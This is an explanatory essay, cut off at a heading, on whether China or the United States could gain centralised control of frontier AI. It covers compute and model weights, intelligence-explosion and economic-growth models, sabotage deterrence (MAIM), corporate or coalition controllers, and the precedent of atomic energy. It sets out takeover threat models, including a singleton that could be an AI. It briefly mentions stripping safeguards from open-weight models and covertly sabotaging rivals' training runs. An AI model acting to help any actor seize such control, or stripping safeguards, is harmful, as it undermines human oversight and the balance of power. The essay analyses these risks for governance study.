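# Could one government gain centralised control over advanced AI? The cases for China and the United States

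## What centralised control would mean, and why China is named

Centralised control over advanced AI is the ability of one actor to decide what the most capable AI systems will be, who may use them and for what, even if the companies that develop them object. National governments are the most likely to gain it, because they can make and enforce laws for the companies within their borders. So far, private companies do most of the development. A few American companies build the strongest systems, a larger group of Chinese companies is some months behind, and both governments have begun to intervene.

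People often name China as the government that might gain centralised control over advanced AI. They argue that its AI companies have close ties to the state and that no court, legislature or election can stop its leaders, whereas all three can stop leaders in the United States. This argument combines several claims about law, politics and technology, and separating them requires a few definitions.

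### The systems and the companies that build them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. A general-purpose system can write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, unlike one that only plays chess. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use nearly the same definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the category by capability alone, not by a fixed size or cost, so the systems that qualify change as the technology improves. These changes can take only months. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), one Chinese model ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. A government that seized every frontier system today would therefore soon have only ordinary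 ones, unless it also controlled the means of building their successors.

A government would control AI chiefly through compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that developers need both to train an AI model and to run it every time somebody uses it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them, ration them or stop them at a border.

Model weights are much harder to keep control of. They are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model without the developer's help or permission. The leading American companies mostly keep their best weights on their own servers and sell access. Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts weights at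 the centre of the debate over openness because other people can reuse and modify what the developer publishes.

Publishing a model can extend a government's influence, but it also weakens the government's control over how the model is used. In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes how a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that never disclose its origin. The committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute. They worry that American businesses will come to depend on such models and so on Beijing, although the Chinese government cannot recall the copies either.

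In December 2026 the leading American developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), followed by Meta (Muse) and SpaceX's AI division (Grok). China has more developers, so a government in Beijing that wanted to control its AI industry would have to control more companies than one in Washington. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assesses seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, builds large models too, and *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of user rankings from the technology news site IT之家, lists the phone maker Xiaomi among the Chinese entries for the last full week of November. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading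 American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China.

### How much control, and by what means

A government "taking over AI" could mean that it controls one company, the whole industry within its borders, or the world's frontier, so that nobody anywhere could build or run the most capable systems without its consent. Only in the third case would the government decide for the rest of the world who can have such systems.

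A government could take over its national AI industry without gaining control of AI worldwide. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a scenario in which the US government, alarmed by catastrophic risks, seizes control of AI development. Through nationalisation and regulation, it and a few allies gain a monopoly over computing resources, data centres, advanced algorithms and talent. Even with nearly complete US control of the national industry, other governments start AI programmes for fear of being left behind, and the result may be an arms race. In another scenario, Chinese organisations announce a breakthrough that surprises other countries, and the frontier of AI development shifts towards China without any new seizure of power there. The scenarios were prompts for discussion with experts and carried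 no probabilities.

The means of control differ as much as the scale, and a government can have one without the rest:

- Ownership gives it a claim on the company's profits and, if the stake is large enough, the power to replace its managers.
- Votes can exceed ownership. A small stake may carry a board seat or a veto.
- Orders about use tell the company whom it must serve or may not serve, and for what purposes.
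- A veto on release lets officials keep a finished model off the market.
- Allocation of chips decides who can train a large model in the first place.
- Limits on staff restrict where researchers may travel or whom they may work for.

China's rules on releases give the state a veto over generative AI services without requiring it to own shares in the companies that make them. Huang and Li report in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* that a company must clear a government vetting process, focused on safety and preventing abuse, before it can introduce such a service there. The vetting does not determine which model the company builds next or how it divides its chips between research and paying customers. Huang and Li report that officials have also discussed making companies defer public releases or exclude some users, such as foreign entities, when a review finds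 sensitive technology. These talks were at an early stage, but they suggest that officials did not regard the existing veto as enough.

A government's control over chips can also differ from its control over the other means. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a Chinese national network that is meant to pool computing resources across public and private data centres, alongside an $8.2 billion state-led fund for AI start-ups. Officials who provide cheap compute have leverage over companies that need it, but much less over companies that can get compute elsewhere. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. If those reports are right, part of China's frontier industry ran on machines outside China. US export controls did not then prevent this, because they covered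 the sale of chips and not remote access to them.

### Control at home and share of the frontier

Whether one government could gain centralised control over advanced AI depends mostly on two things. The first is control at home, meaning how fully the government can command the AI companies, chips and staff within its borders. The second is its share of the frontier, meaning how much of the world's most advanced AI and computing power lies within those borders or within the state's reach.

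A state can have strong control over its own AI companies but a small share of the frontier, or the reverse. A Gulf monarchy that owned its AI companies outright would have nearly total control at home, but it would not control the strongest models in the world. *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, groups the Gulf states with the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers, which hope for an advantage in some part of the technology while the United States and China dominate the whole. If a country's companies built every leading model but its government could not make them do anything, the companies would still make the decisions.

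For that reason, it makes more sense to multiply the two quantities than to add them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets its way with its AI companies 90% of the time, and that those companies hold 10% of the world's frontier AI. It then controls about 9% of the frontier. A government that gets its way only 50% of the time, with companies that hold 70%, controls 35%. To control much of the world's frontier AI, a government therefore needs both a large AI industry and the ability to direct it.

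The arithmetic is crude, mainly because it treats a company six months behind as a slightly smaller version of the leader. That is wrong if a short lead can become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to allow complete world domination. In that case, a large share might be worth nothing if it was acquired slightly too late.

### The claim about China

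In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing China as "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to overtake it, with an autocratic government that runs a high-tech surveillance state. Euronews (2026) reports that this combination made China's government his primary concern. The essay also named democracies competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as Anthropic.

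Spelled out, the case that China is the state best placed to gain centralised control has four premises:

1. China's AI companies answer to the state.
2. No institution in China can block the leadership.
3. Policy lasts, because leaders do not change by election.
4. What China commands is close enough to the frontier to matter.

The premises about companies, institutions and elections concern control at home. Only the remaining premise supports the claim about China's share of the AI frontier.

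Segal has little doubt that the Chinese Communist Party is in charge of the country's AI effort. In his account, it decides the long-term direction and steers private companies towards the government's aims, though he allows that companies and the state sometimes want different things. Others put it more strongly. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, describes them as under the Party's "jurisdiction and control", and the House Homeland Security Committee's report says developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". CNAS holds that the Party collapses the boundaries between state, military and private sector. Jurisdiction alone would prove little, since every company is under some government's jurisdiction. The premise holds only if companies would do what officials asked even when they had good commercial reasons to refuse. It does not require state ownership, and RAND credits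 most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private firms.

The premise about institutions is that nobody else in the country could stop the leaders from using such command. CNAS writes that the party-state "does not tolerate independent power centers". The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* explains that the Chinese constitution rules out any challenge to four basic principles, including the leadership of the Communist Party. It adds that personal freedoms grew with the private economy, but the authorities have kept strict controls on the media, universities and online speech, and have never permitted independent organising. A forum discussion, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, draws a contrast with the United States. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people at almost all mental work. One commenter lists American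 voters, a free press, the judiciary and nonprofits as forces that might stop somebody from using early AGI to concentrate power. The commenter grants that the Party's control is not total, but considers it much greater than that of Western governments.

The third premise is about time. Segal counts stable relations between companies and the state among China's competitive advantages. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the regime had made Xi Jinping "dictator-for-life", and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could make such rule permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police officers who might turn on them, but a robotic force that obeyed one leader perfectly would remove the danger of a coup or a popular revolt. Another commenter in the forum discussion argues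 that the United States will get a couple of chances to change direction radically before the long-term future is settled, while China might not. These arguments are mostly about how long leaders stay in power, but the premise also requires their policy to stay the same during that time.

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told The Korea Times in September 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models was "narrow and fragile". Anthropic considers China the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing frontier AI, and "not far behind" on model intelligence. The House Homeland Security Committee's report goes further, saying that the old assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in critical areas of national security, especially cybersecurity. Other estimates put China further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions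 are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best American model scores 65 points on one index and the best Chinese model 47.

How important such gaps are depends on what "close enough to matter" means. CNAS wants Chinese systems judged by what they can already do. A model that can run a cyber campaign on its own, or suppress dissent at scale, is dangerous even if an American model is better. By that standard, a country can be many months behind and still matter a great deal. But control of the world's frontier depends on how a country's systems compare with others, so a government in second place does not have it, however dangerous its systems are.

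### The same claim in reverse

The United States is usually described as the opposite case, with the largest share of the frontier but weak control at home. American companies answer to their owners and customers, courts and Congress can block a president, and an election every four years can undo what the last administration started. Segal calls the influence of private companies a defining characteristic of the AI age, noting that the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from covered government work. The military was using Anthropic's Claude model to support operations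 in Iran at the time. Segal concludes that it remains an open question whether companies or the state should govern AI in the United States.

If the American government absorbed the frontier laboratories into a national project, it would have the command over companies that people attribute to Beijing, and those companies build the strongest models. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner expected this to happen by 2027 or 2028. Dubach also quotes his remark that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years", through a series of technological revolutions, which fits the more reassuring view that American institutions are a lasting barrier to centralised control.

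## Theoretical arguments for and against a single controller

Bostrom calls the most extreme form of centralised control a singleton. This is a world order in which one agency makes the highest-level decisions and can prevent any threat to its rule. The agency could be a dictator, a democratic world government or an AI. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton, though it might choose not to.

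People who expect control over AI to end up in one place usually give one of three reasons. Training costs may rise until only one project can pay them. AI systems that do AI research may put the leading developer too far ahead for others to catch up. Or governments may decide that the technology is too dangerous to leave to companies. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, reply to each in an appendix to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They ask only whether Western development will end up in a single project, not whether one actor will control frontier AI everywhere, and some of their replies are more convincing for that narrower question.

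### Rising costs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and that another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. Such a training run would need tens of millions of advanced chips, about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. Almost no company could pay for this, so Belfield concluded that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest developers in the world.

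Hadshar and Davidson agree that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but they see no reason why the number should fall to one. Suppose training costs each company $100 billion and total revenue from the resulting systems is $250 billion. If a second company enters and takes half the revenue, each earns $125 billion and still covers its costs. If total revenue is only $150 billion, each earns $75 billion and loses money. There is room for a second project when total revenue is more than twice the cost of training, and for a third when it is more than three times the cost.

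This calculation assumes that total revenue stays the same when a competitor enters. Competition usually lowers prices, so a monopolist's revenue might have to be well above double its costs before a competitor could enter profitably. Hadshar and Davidson grant that a single project could be more efficient, since society would pay for training only once. But markets do not always produce the cheapest arrangement, competition may lead to enough innovation to justify the extra cost, and antitrust law works against monopolies.

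The cost argument is even weaker between countries, because a government that fears depending on a rival's AI can pay for a project that loses money, just as it pays for an army. Rising costs might leave only one project in the United States and one in China, but they would not by themselves eliminate either.

### AI that improves AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times the speed of a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The first country to start this process might gain a lead that lasted for years or indefinitely.

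Whether such a process speeds up or fizzles out depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that researchers commonly use:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the capability of the AI, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

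In some recent models, A is the efficiency with which AI uses compute, the amount of compute is fixed, and r = 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much additional research comes from additional AI researchers. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is explosive if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

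Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to reach infinity, since some limit would stop it first. He also shows that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed for one round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero, which is a stricter condition than most models imply. This cannot happen if every new system takes at least a few weeks to train and test.

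However, a leader can pull far ahead without infinite growth. Whenever growth is faster than exponential, a constant lead of a few months becomes a widening gap in capability, because the leader fits more and more doublings into those months. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of self-improving AI because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Hadshar and Davidson say they are very concerned about this risk but think good policy could make it very small. Outsiders could oversee how the leading project trains and uses its AI. Policy could also require the project to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It could further require the project to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of its best model, which would limit how far ahead the project could get.

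These rules need an enforcer stronger than whoever runs the leading project. A government could impose them on a company. But if the leading project belongs to the government, that government would have to impose them on itself, and a foreign rival could do little more than ask it to comply. The countermeasures are therefore much better suited to stopping a company from taking control than to stopping a state.

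### Government takeover for security reasons

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner explains why he expects the US government to take charge of AGI development. He argues that start-ups cannot protect model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that chief executives should not have sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also argues that competing companies may not slow down when safety requires it, and that only a government could enforce limits on other countries. He expects officials to act late and then suddenly, as in March 2020, when the United States shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within a few weeks.

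He does not think this has to be literal nationalisation. The Pentagon might deal with AI companies as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or developers, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Hadshar and Davidson reply that a government can be heavily involved without creating a single project, for example through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. Aschenbrenner also mentions defence contracts, so the two sides disagree less about the government's role than about whether the laboratories would merge.

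A government could have a great deal of control over AI companies without merging them. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the US government already has this kind of control over defence companies, though it typically owns no stake in them. It is their main customer, issues their security clearances, places its own staff in their facilities, and can make them fill its orders first. If three AI companies were in that position, the government could decide much of what they built even if they remained separate. Hadshar and Davidson stress that keeping the companies separate would still have one advantage, because more people outside the government would have the expertise to notice an abuse of power and a reason to expose it.

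The security argument also explains national control of AI much better than global control. If the US government took over American AI because it feared China, the Chinese government would have the same reason to take over Chinese AI. There would then be two controllers, unless one later gained a large lead over the other.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), another Forethought paper, Davidson examines one way a country might pull ahead of the others. It could do so without attacking anybody, by growing until the rest of the world economy was tiny in comparison.

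In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson's central assumption is that AGI would make an economy's growth rate rise as the economy gets larger. Once AI systems and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can invest its output in building more of them, which increases output further. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much, so the argument applies only if they are wrong.

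The equation that he uses for illustration is the one in Ord's paper with r equal to 2:

dY/dt = kY², which has the solution Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y is a country's output and Y₀ is its initial output. The growth rate is kY, where k is a constant, so doubling the size of an economy doubles its growth rate. Output grows without limit as time t approaches 1/(kY₀), which comes sooner for an economy that starts larger.

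If a leader starts with an output of 2, a follower starts with 1, and k is 0.05 per year, the leader initially grows by 10% a year and the follower by 5%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |
| 9.8 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |
| 10 | no limit | 2 | approaches 100% |

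By year 10, the leader's output has grown without limit, while the follower's has only doubled. The follower is on the same curve but ten years behind, and this delay is enough to make it irrelevant.

The table covers two economies that do not trade with each other. If they instead traded so freely that each one's growth rate depended on their combined output, both would start by growing at 15% a year and reach the explosion after less than seven years, but the leader's share would stay at two-thirds throughout. Trade makes both countries richer sooner, so a leader that wants to dominate has to refuse to trade and give up that short-run gain.

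The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with each other as a bloc, they would outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everybody else. He thinks an AI lead could plausibly take the United States past that mark. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

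Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others for essential goods. Chips are the clearest example, because making them involves many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leading country would still have the same share of world output, and if its economy were doubling every year, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

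**Copying.** Countries behind the frontier can adopt technology that others had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Incomplete copying slows the leader's rise without stopping it. Suppose the follower can use half of the leader's advantage, so that its growth rate is always halfway between the leader's rate and the rate its own size would give it. In year 9.8, its output is then about 12 instead of 2, and the leader's share is 89% instead of 98%. If the follower could use the whole advantage, the leader's share would never rise above two-thirds.

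Davidson expects a lot of copying, but says he is least sure about how complete it would be. For example, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model and one graph of the model's performance made similar systems much easier for others to build. But copying might not keep up with invention. If the leader's AI invents products a hundred times faster than people can, and foreign engineers still need months to take one apart and reproduce it, the copy will be obsolete before it is finished. This matters much less if the follower has AI that is nearly as good, or can rent the leader's.

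**Physical limits.** Suppose no economy can produce more than 100. The leader reaches this ceiling in year 9.8 and stops growing. The follower continues along its curve, reaching 4 in year 15 and the same ceiling in year 19.8. The leader's dominance is temporary, but for most of a decade it produces more than 90% of the total.

The leader's actions in those years could decide whether its dominance lasts. Davidson's other route to dominance is to seize unclaimed resources, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system, in which case space would not increase its share. But a country that claimed its portion while it had 90% of world output could keep 90% of the solar system after the others had caught up technologically.

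A country could outgrow the world only by deliberate effort. AI companies in the United States would want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are there. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, so Germany ends up with the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that increased its own GDP. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies were extending their export controls to try to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same if China led in AI.

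This condition is a strong form of control at home. A government that can order its companies to turn down profitable sales has a better chance of outgrowing the rest of the world than one that cannot, which favours the kind of state China is often said to be. But this power does not help a country that starts with too small a share.

Economic dominance also does not guarantee control over other states. The American economy is vastly larger than North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Davidson sets military questions aside. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or make a missile defence good enough to prevent retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the opposing view of the political scientist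 James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. If Fearon is right, a country could produce 98% of the world's output and still have to bargain with several others.

### Theft, coalitions and sabotage

If one country pulled ahead, other governments would respond, and their cheapest option would be to steal its models. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone could let an attacker spy on most AI companies. Hadshar and Davidson think that one large project would be harder to steal from than several smaller ones but would also attract more serious attempts, and they do not know which effect is larger.

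A rival that steals the leader's model still needs enough compute to run it, and if the leader's AI is improving quickly, the copy may be out of date within weeks. Theft therefore does most to preserve a balance of power when progress is slow, or when the thief already has a lot of chips.

Rivals could also unite to stop a single entity from taking control. The forum essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* defines an AI hegemon as an entity that gains so much power from superintelligence that no rival or coalition can effectively constrain it. The entity must first reach a self-sustaining level of power, which the essay calls escape velocity, before others can recognise the threat, agree on a response and carry it out. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all expanded quickly at first, but their enemies had time to unite once they slowed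 down. The alliance against Hitler included both the United States and the Soviet Union. On this view, a transition to superintelligence that takes ten years is much less likely to produce a hegemon than a faster one.

Three failed conquests are too few to establish a general rule, and all three took years, which gave the coalitions time to form. The argument is useful mainly for comparing how fast a lead grows with how fast alliances form. A lead in AI might grow in months, while alliances have usually taken years.

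Threats of sabotage could prevent a monopoly faster than an alliance could. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no superpower would let another approach a monopoly on superintelligence, because its own survival would be threatened whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. Neither side would try for a monopoly, since each would expect the other to disable the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government would begin with espionage, and could then have insiders or hackers covertly spoil a training run, attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building. Defence would be difficult, since an underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

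AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) replies that MAIM works only if each country can see how close the other is to superintelligence, which is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of those capabilities are often wrong. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

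Some researchers also doubt that governments would carry out the threat. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney argue that the proposal can't be relied on for stability. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They add that a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better security may gradually make covert sabotage impossible, leaving missile strikes as the only threat, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

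*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show how an AI race differs from a nuclear standoff. Let V be what a country gains from a successful first strike, π the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage the country suffers if it fails, and I the cost of the attack. Striking first is worthwhile only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only when the prize is above 102. If the chance of success is one in ten, the prize has to be above 910. Arsenals that can survive a first strike make the chance of success very small, so attacking is almost never worthwhile and both sides wait.

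In the paper's model of an AI race, the follower can deter the leader only before the leader has a superintelligence that obeys it, because afterwards the follower has nothing left to retaliate with. This assumes that the leader would dominate in every domain, including being able to disarm a nuclear power. If nuclear arsenals remained secure, the follower could still use its own to retaliate.

Some analysts doubt that the first country to build AGI would stay ahead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives governments into an all-out race. They would rather make the United States resilient enough to cope if a rival built AGI first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon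 in which countries try to spread AI through their economies. In July 2026, RAND researchers argued that countries or companies that lost the initial race could still pull ahead later if they were somewhat better at withstanding the disruption AI causes. This is plausible if AI progress levels off after the initial race, but much less so if it keeps accelerating.

### A company or a coalition as the single controller

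The single controller could be a company rather than a national government. The escape-velocity essay, a response to a public conversation between the investor Gavin Baker and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas and Amodei, asks why some people at Anthropic find it plausible that only one company will remain. One commenter on the essay suggests that AI could ease the coordination problems that have always limited the growth of large organisations. Copies of the same AI could coordinate with each other much better than people can, and better than AI systems from competing companies, so the largest company might become more efficient as it grew.

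Davidson works out what a company would need to outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital, such as machines and factories, than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of this capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its robots and factories doubled every month, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion worth. Davidson estimated that the first doubling after AGI would take about a year, and thought the company would probably fail. He later raised his estimate of its chances, reasoning that the nine months should start only after its AI had finished improving itself and become far more capable.

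The company's own government is a bigger obstacle. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), consider a private company the least likely kind of AGI project to become a de facto world government. The state starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the danger is clear. One commenter on the escape-velocity essay doubts that any human organisation would be in control after a fast transition, but thinks that if one were, it would be the developer rather than the government. The outcome depends largely on whether officials would notice the danger while they could still act.

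Bostrom's open global investment model is meant to give companies some protection from such a takeover. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. In one version, a single "AGI Corp" has official support and buys up or outcompetes its rivals, with foreign countries holding perhaps up to 20% each. Other measures would discourage nationalisation. The company could place data centres abroad, and its chips could be designed to stop working unless enough foreign governments regularly sent a coded signal. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

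Bostrom hopes that the company and the government could each block the other, so that neither would have centralised control. The main weakness, which he acknowledges, is that seizing the company would become more tempting as it approached superintelligence, and promises made years earlier might not hold. The model also would not eliminate foreign competitors, since China might continue its own projects even if it owned shares in the American company.

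MacAskill and Hadshar think a large enough coalition of states would be more capable of becoming a world government than any one country. Other countries could restrain a single government by threatening war or by withholding parts it needs to make chips, but a large enough coalition would include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer potential enemies outside. They also think a coalition would be safer, because the other members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. They favour a group of democracies with fixed, weighted votes and an agreement that expires after some years. Belfield proposed a similar partnership, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together.

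A coalition is less certain to remain a single actor. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Members who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. He thinks a shared ideology, or AI that makes promises binding, could hold a coalition together. This risk is smaller for a single country because its government can stop part of the country from breaking away.

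### What the arguments can establish

According to these arguments, one government could control frontier AI everywhere only if progress accelerated enough to turn a short lead into a gap that rivals could not close by copying. The government would need enough control over its own companies to stop them from selling the technology, and enough security to stop others from stealing it. Its rivals would have to be too slow, or too afraid of war, to stop it from taking control. It would also need a way to counter their nuclear weapons.

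The theoretical arguments do not show how likely a single controller is. Ord's equation gives an explosion or a slowdown depending on whether λ is larger than β, and theory does not supply either number. The worked example's result is dramatic partly because it assumes r = 2 and no copying. Two people could accept all the mathematics and still disagree completely about the danger if one thinks a rival would need three weeks to copy the leader's best model and the other thinks it would need three years.

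## Earlier technologies that governments tried to control

Governments have tried to control other important technologies, and some succeeded for a while. These cases are useful because theory cannot show how likely a government is to take control of AI.

| Technology | Who invented it | How the state took control | How long control lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, United States | University scientists, then an army project | Wartime secrecy, then state ownership by law | World monopoly on the bomb for four years; no private power reactors until 1954 | A Soviet bomb, then a wish for a civilian industry |
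| Railways, United States | Private engineers, mostly British | Presidential order under a wartime law | 26 months | Congress returned them |
| Telephones, United States | Private inventors and companies | Presidential order with the approval of Congress | 12 months | Congress returned them |
| Strong cryptography, United States | Secret agencies, then university researchers independently | Secrecy orders, pressure on researchers, export licences | About 25 years, with less and less effect | Open research, copying, commercial demand |
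| Nuclear weapons and satellites, China | Foreign states | State institutes and the army did all the work | Weapons: to this day. Satellites: until about 2014 | Beijing let private companies into the space industry |
| Chips, China | American companies | State investment funds from 2014 | Continuing, but partial | Has not ended |

### The atomic bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and physicists in several countries discussed it openly until the war. The US Army took charge of the American work in 1942. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) describes how the Army turned laboratory experiments into working plants within three years, in almost complete secrecy. Because the government had built the only nuclear industry, it did not have to seize one.

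The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of every U.S. plant able to produce enough material for a bomb. All fissionable material in the country also became the Commission's property, even if a private laboratory made it later. Nobody could sell or ship uranium ore in any quantity without a licence. The Act revoked patents useful only for making weapons or their material, and gave inventors 60 days to report new discoveries. It promised compensation for what the government took. It also restricted all data on making weapons or fissionable material unless the Commission released them, and anyone who disclosed such data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. *Security Classification of Information* traces these rules to the Manhattan Project, whose rigid controls Congress decided to continue.

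The state owned the plants but hired private corporations to run most of them. Buck notes that the Commission kept this practice from the Army, and that the government had previously used it only in national emergencies. A government that took over AI could likewise own the data centres and weights and leave the companies' staff in place.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Spies at Los Alamos, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two. During those four years the United States did not gain anything like what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, and American leaders were unwilling to start another war.

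The government's control at home outlasted its monopoly abroad, and that control initially grew. According to Buck, President Truman decided in January 1950 to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, and the Commission spent $3 billion on new plants over the next three years. Private companies gained the right to own reactors only in 1954. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now regulates American reactors, attributes this reversal to the same Cold War calculations that had earlier restricted commercial use. An encyclopedia entry, *Atomic Energy Acts*, explains that extreme secrecy no longer served a purpose once the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and that the United States needed allies. The Republicans who then controlled Congress had also always favoured private ownership. Even so, companies could not own nuclear fuel until 1964, and the weapons have always remained under government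 control.

### Railways and telephones in the First World War

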